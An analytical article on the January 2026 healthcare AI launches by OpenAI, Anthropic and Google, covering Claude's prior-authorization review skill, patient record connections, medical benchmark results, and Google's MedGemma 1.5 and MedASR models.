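In this case Claude finds a rule. Under the assessment instructions in *Subskill 1*, it first extracts the main facts from the patient's file, including test findings, earlier treatments and the doctor's reasoning. It then retrieves the full rule and lists the criteria. It checks each criterion against the extracted facts, not the original file. If Claude left something out of the extract, it could conclude that the hospital never sent it.

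The first criterion is that imaging suggests a need for a tissue sample. Claude cites the nodule's size, its growth from 8 to 12 mm in six months, and a PET scan showing that the tissue is metabolically active. It marks the criterion "met", with 95% confidence. If the rule also required a recent test showing that the patient's blood clots normally, and the hospital forgot to send one, Claude would mark that criterion "insufficient". If the file contained a test showing a clotting problem, Claude would mark it "not met".

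The confidence figure is Claude's own estimate. The instructions contain no step for checking it against the outcomes of past cases, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that Claude is right 95 times out of 100 when it reports 95%.

Because one criterion lacks evidence, Claude recommends that the insurer "pend" the request, meaning put it on hold and ask for more information. It also writes an audit document, labelled in its heading as an AI-assisted draft, that sets out the evidence for each criterion. The reviewer must confirm, reject or override the recommendation before Claude prepares the letter to the hospital. When the clotting test arrives, she can approve the biopsy. Under the README, the insurer remains responsible for the decision.

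The layout makes some errors easy to catch. For example, the reviewer can check the nodule's reported growth against the scan report in a few seconds. Finding a fact that Claude omitted is much harder, because she would have to read the whole file, which the skill is supposed to save her from doing.

### Whether the tool speeds approvals or denials

An insurer can use faster reviews to approve more care sooner or to refuse more of it at lower cost. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied about 7.7% of the requests, or about four million, according to AcademyHealth (2026), a health policy research organisation. When patients or providers appealed, they won 80.7% of the time. This suggests that insurers refuse a lot of care they should have covered, especially since, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*,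 only a small fraction of denials are appealed. It doesn't mean that four in five denials were wrong, because people probably appeal the cases they expect to win.

Buntz (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* that a class action against UnitedHealthcare over AI-driven denials was already going ahead when Anthropic made its announcement. He also listed the insurers Elevance and Blue Cross Blue Shield among Anthropic's customers, though that doesn't mean either uses the sample skill.

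Anthropic's main safeguard is the default setting, under which Claude recommends only approval or a pend, never a denial. But the insurer can change this by editing a text file. The *Prior Authorization Decision Rubric*, the file that holds the decision rules, includes instructions for a strict mode:

| What Claude finds | Default recommendation | Recommendation in strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's NPI not verified | Pend | Deny |
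| Invalid diagnosis or procedure code | Pend | Deny |
| Required criterion not met | Pend | Deny |
| Too little evidence on a required criterion | Pend | Pend |
| All required criteria met | Approve | Approve |

In strict mode, a clerical mistake in a code is enough for Claude to recommend refusing a biopsy. Even the default can do harm, because a patient who may have cancer has to wait while the hospital looks for another document.

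Anthropic's files also contradict each other. The main instruction file summarises the policy as an automatic denial when Claude cannot verify the provider, finds an invalid code or finds a criterion unmet. This looks like a leftover from an earlier version. Claude has instructions to read the decision rules before making any recommendation, so their milder default should apply. But because the contradiction could affect denials, insurers would be wise to test which policy Claude follows.

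Anthropic's answer to most of these worries is human review. Its *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes Claude's work as initial checks for a human reviewer to verify, and the README allows no final decision without human action.

A hurried reviewer may treat confirmation as a formality, and the short time allotted makes this more likely. The main file allows three to four minutes for Claude's assessment and one to two for the decision and the letter. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes reading the patient's file would lose much of the promised time saving.

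Anthropic's rules for customers were not entirely clear on this point. NBC News' *Anthropic joins OpenAI's push into health care with new Claude tools* reported that in January the company's usage policy required a qualified professional to review healthcare decisions before they were final. But Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had said that the requirements for high-risk uses applied to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Those dealings include an insurer's letter to a hospital, even though the outcome affects the patient.

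The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force in November 2026 is stricter. It applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude for recommendations in high-risk areas, which include medicine and insurance. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Guidance from CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, goes further on one point by ruling out the use of AI to deny prior authorization automatically.

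### Appeals and patient messages

Anthropic offered both hospitals and insurers help with appeals. A hospital can have Claude gather the patient's records, the coverage rule and the relevant guidelines into a case against a denial, and the insurer can have Claude process the appeal. If appeals take less work to write, more of the wrongly refused claims should be reviewed again. Insurers would also receive many more appeals and have a stronger reason to let software handle them.

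Hospitals receive large numbers of messages through their patient portals. According to Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, Claude can sort hundreds a day in seconds. It picks out the urgent ones, drafts replies to routine questions and sends the rest to the appropriate staff.

Sorting patient messages comes closer to clinical judgment than anything else in the package for hospitals. A patient might ask for a repeat prescription and mention in the last line that her chest has felt tight since Tuesday. If Claude misses the symptom and files the message as routine, a nurse may not open it until the next day. A hospital that receives a wrong denial knows about it and can appeal, but nobody is notified when an urgent message is ranked too low. Hospitals could reduce the risk by having staff read every message the same day and using Claude only to set the order.

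### Medical records for paying subscribers

Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare that Anthropic was focused on organisations, not consumer health. Even so, the company also began letting people in the United States on its paid Pro and Max plans connect their health records to Claude. Beta connections were available immediately for HealthEx, a start-up that gathers patients' records, and Function, which arranges lab tests and helps people interpret the results. Links to Apple Health and Android Health Connect, which hold health and fitness data on phones, were to follow that week through Claude's mobile apps.

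To connect her records, a subscriber turns on HealthEx in Claude, verifies her identity and signs in to her patient portals. HealthEx then combines the records, which can come from more than 50,000 health systems, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026). When she asks a question, Claude requests only the categories of data most likely to matter, such as medications, allergies or recent lab reports. If it isn't clear what is relevant, Claude can ask her whether to look further back.

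This exposes less of her history to Claude, but Claude has to predict what it will need before reading the record, so it can miss a relevant drug even when her connected records are complete.

Anthropic promised that users would have to opt in, could choose what to share, and could change or withdraw permission at any time. It also said it does not train models on their health data. These promises matter because HIPAA does not protect the records a subscriber connects to Claude, just as it does not protect those connected to ChatGPT Health. "HIPAA-ready" describes the products for organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight* also raised the question of what happens to the summaries Claude generates. Disconnecting HealthEx presumably leaves them in the conversation.

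Anthropic said that Claude would help people understand their results and prepare for appointments, and would acknowledge uncertainty and refer them to professionals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more ambitious example at the company's event in San Francisco. While pregnant, his sister and co-founder Daniela had an infection that her doctors thought was viral. She uploaded her data to Claude, which suggested that the infection was bacterial and that she might need antibiotics within 48 hours. Tests proved Claude right, according to *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026). Amodei described Claude's role as giving a second opinion, not replacing a doctor. Buntz called the case a sample of one, and companies rarely publicize cases in which their chatbot was wrong.

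### Additions for drug research

Anthropic also extended Claude for Life Sciences from laboratory work to clinical trials and regulatory submissions. New connectors included Medidata, which has data on past trial enrolment, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. A sample skill drafts trial protocols, and in a demonstration Claude wrote one for a hypothetical Parkinson's drug in about an hour. Kauderer-Abrams advised companies to treat such output as a draft and not to let Claude run "open-loop", meaning without people checking its work.

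### The test scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic argued that simulations of medical work were the best guide to how useful a model would be in practice. It published results on two outside tests for Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model. Buntz reported on 13 January that Opus 4.5 scored 92.3% on MedAgentBench and 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench. His article two days earlier had swapped the two scores, which made Claude look much better at calculation than it was.

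*MedAgentBench* (2025) measures whether a model can work in an electronic health record. It simulates a record system with 100 realistic patient profiles and more than 700,000 records. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks. In one type of task, the model has to interpret a patient's potassium level and work out the right replacement dose. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, the model must plan its requests to the record system, write them in correct FHIR format and finish within eight rounds.

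This is much closer to hospital work than a multiple-choice exam. But *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, points out that the 300 tasks come from only ten templates, so a model that learns to handle one template can pass many tasks. A model that scores 92.3% also still fails about one task in 13, which may be acceptable when a doctor checks its drafts, but not when it places orders on its own.

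MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a description of a patient. Opus 4.5 got nearly four in ten wrong. It could run Python code to do the arithmetic, so many of the errors probably came from choosing the wrong formula or misreading the patient's details. Doctors normally use validated calculators, and Buntz argued that the acceptable error rate for those is effectively zero. A hospital would do better to have Claude use such a calculator than to rely on Claude's own calculations.

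Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5, when given extended time to reason, gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on the company's own honesty tests. It presented this as progress against hallucination, where a model states false information as fact. The improvement may well be real, but outperforming earlier Claude models doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is reliable enough for medicine. Elsa, a Claude-based tool that FDA staff use, had reportedly cited studies that did not exist.

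Banner Health, a hospital group with more than 22,000 clinical providers on its Claude platform, said that 85% of users worked faster and more accurately. It reported no comparison group and did not describe how it measured accuracy, so the figure is closer to a satisfaction survey result than a trial result.

None of these results measured how well Claude judges a prior authorization request, the first use in Anthropic's list of examples. The skill's README lists consistency as a benefit, but a study Buntz cited found that older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave contradictory medical advice up to 40% of the time when asked again. Before using the skill on live requests, an insurer could check both accuracy and consistency by running a few hundred old cases through Claude twice, including some denials that patients later overturned on appeal, and comparing the answers.

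## 13 January: Google's open models for medical images and speech

On 13 January, Google announced two models for developers, MedGemma 1.5 and the dictation model MedASR. Neither came with an app, so doctors and patients could use them only through software built by others. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, described both as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt, free for research and commercial use.

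Only MedGemma 1.5 was new that day. Google said in its post that it had "recently released" MedASR, and its *Model documentation* gives 18 December 2025 as the model's creation date. Google's list of updates gives 19 December as the date MedASR was introduced, which is consistent with developers' forum posts about it from that month.

### A model that fits on a laptop

MedGemma 1.5 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone who accepts Google's terms can download its weights, or parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of ChatGPT and Claude on computers they control, so a hospital has to send its data there to use them. Much of MedGemma's training data, including scans from a chain of American radiology centres, is still private, so outsiders can't inspect all of it.

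The model is small, with about 4 billion weights. Ollama, a service for running models locally, offers a compressed 3.3-gigabyte version for download, which a good laptop can run offline.

A hospital can keep patient data on site, so it needs no business associate agreement (BAA) with Google. A clinic can keep using the models when its internet connection drops. Running costs are also low. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of the first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma at one five-hundredth that of the most expensive model in the comparison.

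A fixed copy also suits a hospital that has spent months checking a model, because a cloud company may replace the model it offers at any time. Sellergren and colleagues accepted that the largest commercial models may still be better for users who want the best performance across many tasks and don't need these advantages.

The drawback is that the hospital, or a company it hires, has to do the testing, retraining and security work. Google cannot fix a mistake in a copy on someone else's server. Small rural hospitals would benefit most from an offline model but are the least likely to employ anyone who can adapt one.

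### From a scan to a stack of pictures

The first MedGemma models could interpret single flat images, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a rash. A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional volume, usually stored as a stack of cross-sections called slices. The part of MedGemma that processes images accepts only flat colour pictures, so Google kept that part and changed its input. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure.

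Software first turns each slice into a picture of 896 by 896 pixels. A CT scanner measures density over a much wider range than a screen can show in shades of grey, so radiologists look at the same slice under several settings. Google's method combines three settings in one colour picture. The red channel covers the range from air-filled lung to dense bone, the green channel covers mainly soft tissue, and the blue channel covers a narrow range that brings out fresh bleeding in the brain. MRI pictures stay grey because MRI values have no fixed scale.

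The model then receives up to 85 numbered slices, followed by the patient's history and a question such as whether the scan shows a lung nodule. It answers yes or no. If the scan has more than 85 slices, the software picks 85 at even intervals to save memory. With 300 slices, each a millimetre thick, it would keep roughly one in three or four, and a nodule two millimetres across could fall between the slices it keeps.

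The image of a pathology slide, a thin piece of tissue viewed under a microscope, is much larger. The software finds the areas that contain tissue, divides them into square patches and passes at most 126 patches to the model, chosen at random but kept in their original order. At the highest of the three magnifications Google used, a patch is about half a millimetre wide, so a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square would produce over 1,000 patches, and the model would receive about one in nine. That may be enough to recognise a large tumour, but a small cluster of cancer cells could easily be in a patch the model never receives.

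### Google's scores against the previous version

Golden and Mahvar compared MedGemma 1.5 with the first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on a series of tests. These are the main results:

| Test | What the model had to do | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT Dataset 1 (internal) | Say whether a CT scan shows a given condition | 58% | 61% |
| MRI Dataset 1 (internal) | Say whether an MRI scan shows a given condition | 51% | 65% |
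| MedQA (public) | Answer multiple-choice medical exam questions | 64% | 69% |
| EHRQA (Google's own) | Answer questions about synthetic patient records | 68% | 90% |
| Lab reports (three internal sets, one public) | Extract test names, values and units | 60% | 78% |

The jump on patient records is the least informative result, although it looks the most impressive. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* notes that Google trained the new model, but not the old small one, on examples from EHRQA. A fairer comparison is EHRNoteQA, which uses real hospital discharge summaries that neither version was trained on. On that test, the score rose from 79.4% to 80.4%. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general-purpose model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 90.6%.

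The lab report gain has a similar explanation. Google added training examples from its three internal sets, and the scores on those sets rose. On the public set, which has only 14 reports, both versions scored 85%.

The improvement on scans is better evidence of a new ability. On MRI, the old model's 51% was no better than guessing, while the new one beat Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 55.5%. The new model and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 61% on CT. A small model with the right training data can therefore match or beat a large general one on images, but it falls far behind on text, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.1% on MedQA.

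On chest X-rays, MedGemma 1.5 was much better at drawing a box around a named part of the anatomy. The average overlap between its box and the correct one rose from 3% to 38%. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 66% at classifying a condition as improved, unchanged or worse between two X-rays.

Google reported an even larger gain on pathology slides, where the model's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.02 to 0.49, about the same as the score of PolyPath, a model built for that task. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's diagnosis matches the pathologist's in words and word order. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, because "negative for malignancy" and "positive for malignancy" match on two words out of three. Google also used ROUGE-L as a reward in training, which would have taught the model to imitate the wording of reports.

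The new version scored lower than the old one on some tests, including PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts (73.4% to 67.6%), and SLAKE, which asks questions about medical images (72.3 to 59.8). The technical report calls the losses on image questions minor and points to weaknesses in the tests. A developer whose product depends on one of those tasks might still prefer the old version, which remains free to use.

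### What 61% accuracy would mean in a clinic

MedGemma 1.5 was right 61% of the time on Google's CT tests and 65% on its MRI tests. Google balanced the tests so that half the scans for each condition showed it and half did not, which means random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model did only 11 points better than chance on CT and 15 on MRI.

Conditions are much rarer among ordinary patients than in a balanced test. Suppose a hospital used the model to look for a condition present in 50 of every 1,000 scans, and the model was right 61% of the time both for patients with the condition and for those without it. It would find about 30 of the 50 cases, miss 20, and raise false alarms for about 370 patients without the condition. Only about one alarm in 13 would be correct, and a radiologist would still have to check all 1,000 scans because of the missed cases.

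The model's true accuracy may be somewhat higher than the 61% it scored, though not plausibly high enough for patient care. Google used software and a Gemini model to extract the correct answers from radiologists' written reports, and a radiologist checked only a sample. If a report didn't mention a condition, the test counted it as absent. Some of the model's apparent errors could therefore be conditions that the radiologist saw but didn't write down.

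Google described the new imaging abilities as early and imperfect, and repeated its warning that outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis". That wording also matters for medical device law, which generally covers software that analyses medical images. The scores are for the model as downloaded, but Google expected developers to retrain it on their own scans. These tests don't measure how well it performs after retraining, which is what a hospital needs to know.

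### Tests outside Google

Two groups have since tested MedGemma 1.5 on CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans labelled for 18 findings. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, the US National Institutes of Health and others, reported an F1 score of 0.303 for MedGemma on 3,002 scans and 0.614 for the group's own model. F1 combines the share of real findings a model detects with the share of its reported findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison favoured NVIDIA's model, because it had trained on other scans from CT-RATE and MedGemma had not. But Google's own test on CT-RATE gave MedGemma a lower score, 0.269.

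The second test helps show how low these scores are. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) tested MedGemma and four other models at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. In its sample of 100 CT-RATE scans, the correct answer was "yes" for about 17% of the questions. A program that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of up to about 0.29 at that rate.

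However, MedGemma can partly tell scans with a finding from those without. Erickson and Salehi also looked at the probability it gave to each answer. In pairs of one scan with a finding and one without, the scan with the finding got the higher probability of "yes" about 71% of the time, on average. The model's cutoff for answering "yes" is poorly set, but a developer can often correct the cutoff using local cases, which costs much less than retraining the model.

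The same problem was more extreme on brain MRI. When Erickson and Salehi asked MedGemma which of four scanner settings had produced each image, it gave the same answer for 99.8% of 400 scans. In a test of blurring caused by patients moving, it ranked the scans from best to worst more accurately than the other models did, but it called 93% of them severely affected when only 45% were.

MedGemma's most worrying result came from a text-only test. The researchers gave it written descriptions of medical devices, such as implants, and asked which were safe in an MRI scanner, whose magnet can move or heat some metals. It labelled none of the 333 unsafe devices as unsafe.

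The Mayo test put MedGemma at a disadvantage by showing it one slice at a time, although Google designed the new version to take in many together, and by requiring a single-letter answer with no reasoning. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what MedGemma can do when used as Google intended, but they do show the risk of a developer using it in some other way without checking. MedGemma did well at finding diagnoses in written radiology reports, though all four of the other models did too.

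### MedASR and the trouble with word error rate

Doctors have dictated their notes for decades, and software that transcribes them incorrectly creates errors in patients' records. The standard measure of such software is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the doctor said.

A doctor might dictate, "The patient has hypotension so please stop her lisinopril today." Hypotension is blood pressure that is too low, and lisinopril would lower it further. If the software writes "hypertension", which means high blood pressure, it gets one of the ten words wrong, an error rate of 10%. That mistake reverses the diagnosis and makes the instruction look wrong. Writing "a patient" instead of "the patient" also gives an error rate of 10% but does no harm.

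Google reported that MedASR had a word error rate of 5.2% on recordings of radiologists describing chest X-rays, compared with 12.5% for Whisper large-v3, a general speech model from OpenAI. MedASR reached 5.2% with a second, simple model that predicts which words tend to follow each other in medical notes. Without it, the rate was 6.6%, according to Google's model documentation, slightly worse than the 5.9% of Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

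MedASR had a much clearer lead on Google's private recordings of doctors in other specialties. In family medicine its error rate was 5.8%, against 14.6% for Gemini and 32.5% for Whisper. Google had trained MedASR on about 5,000 hours of dictation from the same collection, though Wu, Variani and colleagues (*MedASR*, 2026) tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. They also stressed its small size. With 105 million parameters, it is about a fortieth as large as MedGemma 1.5 and can run on a doctor's own device, so the recording can stay there.

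Wu and colleagues call writing "hypo-" for "hyper-" a safety failure. In Google's check for such mistakes, reviewers looked at only 100 transcripts for errors in drug names, doses and diagnoses, and found the results acceptable under the company's policies. If one transcript in 100 contained a dangerous mistake on average, a sample of that size would contain none more than a third of the time.

In September 2026, an outside study, *MedWER* (Behling, 2026), tested MedASR without the helper model on mock consultations between doctors and patients. MedASR got 42.8% of the words wrong, while a small version of Whisper got 19.1% wrong. MedASR had been trained on doctors dictating alone into good microphones, which sounds very different from a conversation. On recordings of accented English full of drug names, MedASR did better than Whisper, getting 17.9% of words wrong against 23%. The gap was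 wider for medical terms alone, at 18.6% against 30.8%.

The results matter because Google promoted MedASR for conversations as well as dictation. Slator's *Google Launches MedASR, an Open Medical Speech-to-Text Model* describes a developer using it to transcribe a patient's visit and MedGemma to draft the notes. With two in five words wrong, MedGemma would have to fill in much of what the doctor said, and the errors could be hard to notice in a fluent note. A developer would need to retrain MedASR on conversations before using it this way. Google also warned that it had trained the model only on English, mostly from speakers raised in the United States, and that the model might not recognize drugs introduced in the past ten years.

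### What developers built, and MedGemma 2

Google gave two examples of MedGemma in use. Qmed Asia, a Malaysian company, adapted it for a chatbot that answers questions about the country's more than 150 clinical guidelines. Taiwan's national health insurer used it to extract data from over 30,000 pathology reports for a study of patients facing lung cancer surgery. The second use suits the model well because an occasional error matters less in statistics about thousands of people than in one patient's diagnosis, and staff can check a sample of the extracted data against the original reports.

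To encourage more projects, Google launched the MedGemma Impact Challenge on 13 January, with $100,000 in prizes, on its competition site Kaggle. More than 850 teams took part. The winners, announced on 26 March, included EpiCast, which detects disease outbreaks in West Africa; Sunny, which tracks skin health; and FieldScreen AI, which screens for tuberculosis. A small offline model could do the most good screening patients in places with few doctors, though a missed case there is also least likely to be checked again.

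Google replaced MedGemma 1.5 within a year. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the successor on 3 December 2026, for use on servers or offline devices. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the larger version has about 25 billion parameters and is for hospital servers, while the smaller one can run on a phone. *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that the small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1%, and that the new models can look things up in patient records and cite the guidelines they rely on. MedQA measures medical knowledge, so the score does not show whether the model has become better at interpreting scans.

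### Was Google absent?

Some commentators said in January that Google was missing from the competition for consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic had just begun offering to connect people's medical records to a chatbot, but Google's chatbot, Gemini, had no similar feature. Google seemed well placed to build one because it had signed the 2025 pledge on patient records and had a partnership with b.well, the company that supplied the records for ChatGPT Health.

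Google was missing from the contest over dedicated health products, but its search engine was already answering medical questions with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the usual links. Far more people were probably getting health information from Google's AI than from OpenAI's new ChatGPT Health, which was open to a small group of early users at the time.

On 2 January the Guardian published an investigation into misleading health advice in Google's AI Overviews. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of what patients should do, since many struggle to keep their weight up. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease might think they were healthy.

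By 11 January, two days before the MedGemma announcement, Google had removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests. The Guardian found that slightly different wording could still produce a summary. Google declined to discuss individual removals and said it worked on broad improvements when summaries lacked context.

The episode may have made Google more cautious about launching a health chatbot, though the company has not said so. Developers who download MedGemma must accept terms that call for validation before use, but people who searched for their liver test results got an AI-written answer they had not asked for at the top of the page.

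## How the three launches differed, and whether they were a race

ChatGPT Health and the record connections in Claude offered similar functions to similar users, while Google's models were for software developers. The table compares what each company offered in January. OpenAI's two launches have separate columns because they came with different legal terms.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenAI for Healthcare | Claude for Healthcare | MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR |
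|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 January | 8 January | 11 January | 13 January (MedASR came out in December) |
| Intended user | The public | Hospital staff; developers | Hospitals, insurers and health companies; individual subscribers | Developers |
| Data reached | The user's medical records, Apple Health, wellness apps, uploaded files | Medical studies and guidelines; the hospital's own documents | Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes, provider registry, PubMed; subscribers' own records and lab results | Whatever the developer supplies |
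| Form of access | Waitlist; not open to Europe's main markets; record connections in the US only | Through OpenAI's sales team or its API | Immediate; record connections in beta and in the US only | Download or Google Cloud |
| Price or plan | Free and paid personal plans | Business contract | All paid plans; Pro and Max for record connections | Free; the developer pays for computing |
| HIPAA position | Not covered; no BAA | BAA available | "HIPAA-ready" for organisations; subscribers' own connections not covered | No BAA with Google needed for a copy on the hospital's own machines |
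| Stated limits | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Clinicians make the final decisions | Claude should admit uncertainty and refer people to professionals | Developers must validate and adapt; outputs should not directly inform diagnosis or treatment |

All of these limits leave someone outside the company to check the output. In a hospital that person is the clinician, and with Google's models it is first the developer. With ChatGPT Health, or a subscriber's own records in Claude, it is the patient, who is the least able to check the answer and has the least recourse if it is wrong. A doctor has professional duties and can face a malpractice claim. A consumer AI company writes its own contract with users, and *Health Care Without the Hospital*, an analysis of the two chatbots by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that only a contract governs that relationship.

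### Patients for OpenAI, professionals for Anthropic?

Many accounts of that week divided the market neatly. *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* described OpenAI as serving patients and Anthropic as serving healthcare professionals, and attributed the split to OpenAI's existing strength with consumers and Anthropic's with businesses. VCU, a university in Virginia, gave a similar description.

Both compared Claude for Healthcare with ChatGPT Health and paid little or no attention to the hospital products OpenAI had announced in between. The summary is about right if you leave those products out. It also fits how Anthropic saw itself. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs its health and life sciences work, called the business label "fair" in Upstarts Media's *Anthropic And OpenAI Are Doubling Down On Health* and said the company put most of its energy into the problems of large organisations.

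OpenAI objected to being described as the consumer company. A spokesperson told Upstarts Media that healthcare was among the fastest-growing parts of its enterprise business, and that people who used ChatGPT at home were creating demand for it in hospitals. Every founder and expert the outlet spoke to still considered OpenAI more consumer-focused than Anthropic. Deena Shakir, a partner at the investment firm Lux Capital, came closest to agreeing with OpenAI. She didn't think the division was "that clean", because OpenAI already worked with large health systems, while Anthropic's work seemed to her to be at an earlier stage and focused more on drug companies.

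The customer lists give her some support. OpenAI named eight hospital organisations. Kahn listed six of Anthropic's partners, and only Banner Health runs hospitals. Three were drug makers, and the others were the cancer data company Flatiron and the life sciences software company Veeva. But counting names is a crude measure. According to *Healthcare AI market heats up* in Becker's Hospital Review, Banner had given its Claude-based platform to more than 55,000 employees in six states, whereas OpenAI didn't reveal how widely any of its eight were using ChatGPT for Healthcare.

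The summary is no more accurate about patients. On 11 January, an American with a paid Claude subscription could connect her medical records immediately, while most people who wanted to do the same in ChatGPT were on a waitlist. Anthropic's product was therefore more accessible to that subscriber, even though the company was supposedly focused on businesses. OpenAI's potential audience was far larger, partly because it accepted people on free plans.

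OpenAI and Anthropic both targeted patients and hospitals, with OpenAI putting more weight on patients. They differed mainly on insurers, because only Anthropic made them a serious offer. Anthropic offered a tool to the insurers' staff who review prior authorization requests, while OpenAI offered hospitals a template for writing those requests.

### Separate products or a single launch

OpenAI sold its patient and hospital products separately, each with its own way of getting access, while Anthropic combined the two in what MedCity News' *Anthropic Follows OpenAI Into Healthcare* called a single platform. The difference affects more than marketing because HIPAA treats patients and hospitals so differently.

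Because its products were separate, OpenAI could give each a clear legal status. Its list of products that come with a BAA, *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, a later version for clinicians and some forms of the API, but not ChatGPT Health. The similar names still cause some confusion. Even Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises on health law, wrote that several major hospitals were rolling out ChatGPT Health to their teams, when they were actually rolling out ChatGPT for Healthcare.

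Anthropic's single launch caused more serious confusion. One version of its announcement, *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*, said providers, payers and "consumers" could use Claude for medical purposes "through HIPAA-ready products". Femtech Insider, a trade publication, repeated this. The version now on Anthropic's website replaces consumers in that sentence with health tech companies and startups, and describes the tools for individuals in a separate sentence that doesn't mention HIPAA.

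The newer wording is correct, but a subscriber who read the earlier version could reasonably have concluded that HIPAA would protect the records she connected.

OpenAI and Anthropic also handled patient data differently inside their chatbots. OpenAI built a separate space with its own memory. Anthropic brought the records into Claude through connectors and, according to *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare as OpenAI acquires medical data startup*, kept health data out of Claude's memory. Anthropic's approach makes health details less likely to surface in an unrelated chat, but it prevents Claude from building up an understanding of a long illness across conversations.

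### The case for a race

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released medical AI within seven days, and some reporters saw Anthropic's launch as a response to OpenAI's. Kahn wrote that it was "no coincidence" that Anthropic's launch followed OpenAI's by a few days. pharmaphorum's *JPM* called Claude for Healthcare Anthropic's "answer" to OpenAI. Both inferred this from the timing, and neither quoted anyone at Anthropic saying that OpenAI had influenced the date.

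The companies' actions are better evidence of a race. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health when only a small group could use it, and took more than six months to make it widely available. A company with no reason to hurry could have waited until the product was ready. OpenAI also bought Torch, a medical data startup, for a reported $100 million around the time of Anthropic's launch.

Both companies had a financial motive. *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* put US health spending at around $5 trillion a year, including $1 trillion on administration. Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare that healthcare and life sciences were among Anthropic's largest bets. He also told Upstarts Media to expect "increasingly specialized products", some of which would compete with the startups that build on Claude.

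Being first may also be an advantage. Sam Toole, an investor at Primary Venture Partners, expected one of the big AI companies to become the place where people bring their health data together, ahead of any startup. In *The health AI agent rush*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argued that the difficulty of switching becomes "prohibitive" once someone has connected years of records to one platform. I think that's too strong, or at least it was in January. The original records stay with the hospitals, and a patient can sign in to the same portals from a rival chatbot, although she can't easily move her history of conversations.

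### Other reasons for the timing

The J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, the industry's main gathering for investors, explains much of the timing. It ran from 12 to 15 January in San Francisco, and more than 150 health systems attended, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways from the 2026 J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference* (2026). Anthropic made its announcement on the Sunday before the conference opened, an unusual day for a product launch, but one when potential customers were arriving in town. The conference explains the timing of ChatGPT Health less well, because ordinary patients don't attend. But investors and journalists do, and Rock Health's *When care begins at the chat box* called the momentum from the OpenAI and Anthropic launches the event's biggest takeaway.

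The products had also been in preparation too long to be reactions to one another. OpenAI had worked with physicians for two years. Anthropic had hired Kauderer-Abrams about six months earlier and released its laboratory tools in October. Both companies had signed the pledge on patient records the previous July. In the four days after ChatGPT Health appeared, Anthropic could have moved an announcement or rewritten a press release, but it could hardly have negotiated and built its connections with HealthEx and Function.

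Kauderer-Abrams also offered a technical reason. Microsoft and Google had both launched personal health records and later shut them down. He suggested to Fierce Healthcare that the industry had been "a bit misguided" in trying to put all the records in one place, and that AI models could now connect scattered systems. Better models probably did make these products more attractive to build, but ChatGPT Health and Claude both still relied on an outside company to gather and combine the records.

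Google fits the idea of a race least well. MedGemma 1.5 updated a series that had begun the previous May, and MedASR was already available. In their announcement, Golden and Mahvar attributed the update to feedback from developers and did not mention the conference or the rival chatbots. Three days after the MedGemma release, Olson (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT’s AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw* that Google was "notably absent", and suggested that it knew from experience how badly health products could backfire.

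Other lists of the competitors also leave out Google. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that three of the largest technology companies had announced health products in less than a week. Its third company was Amazon, which launched on 22 January, 15 days after OpenAI. Christakis counted five companies between January and March, none of them Google.

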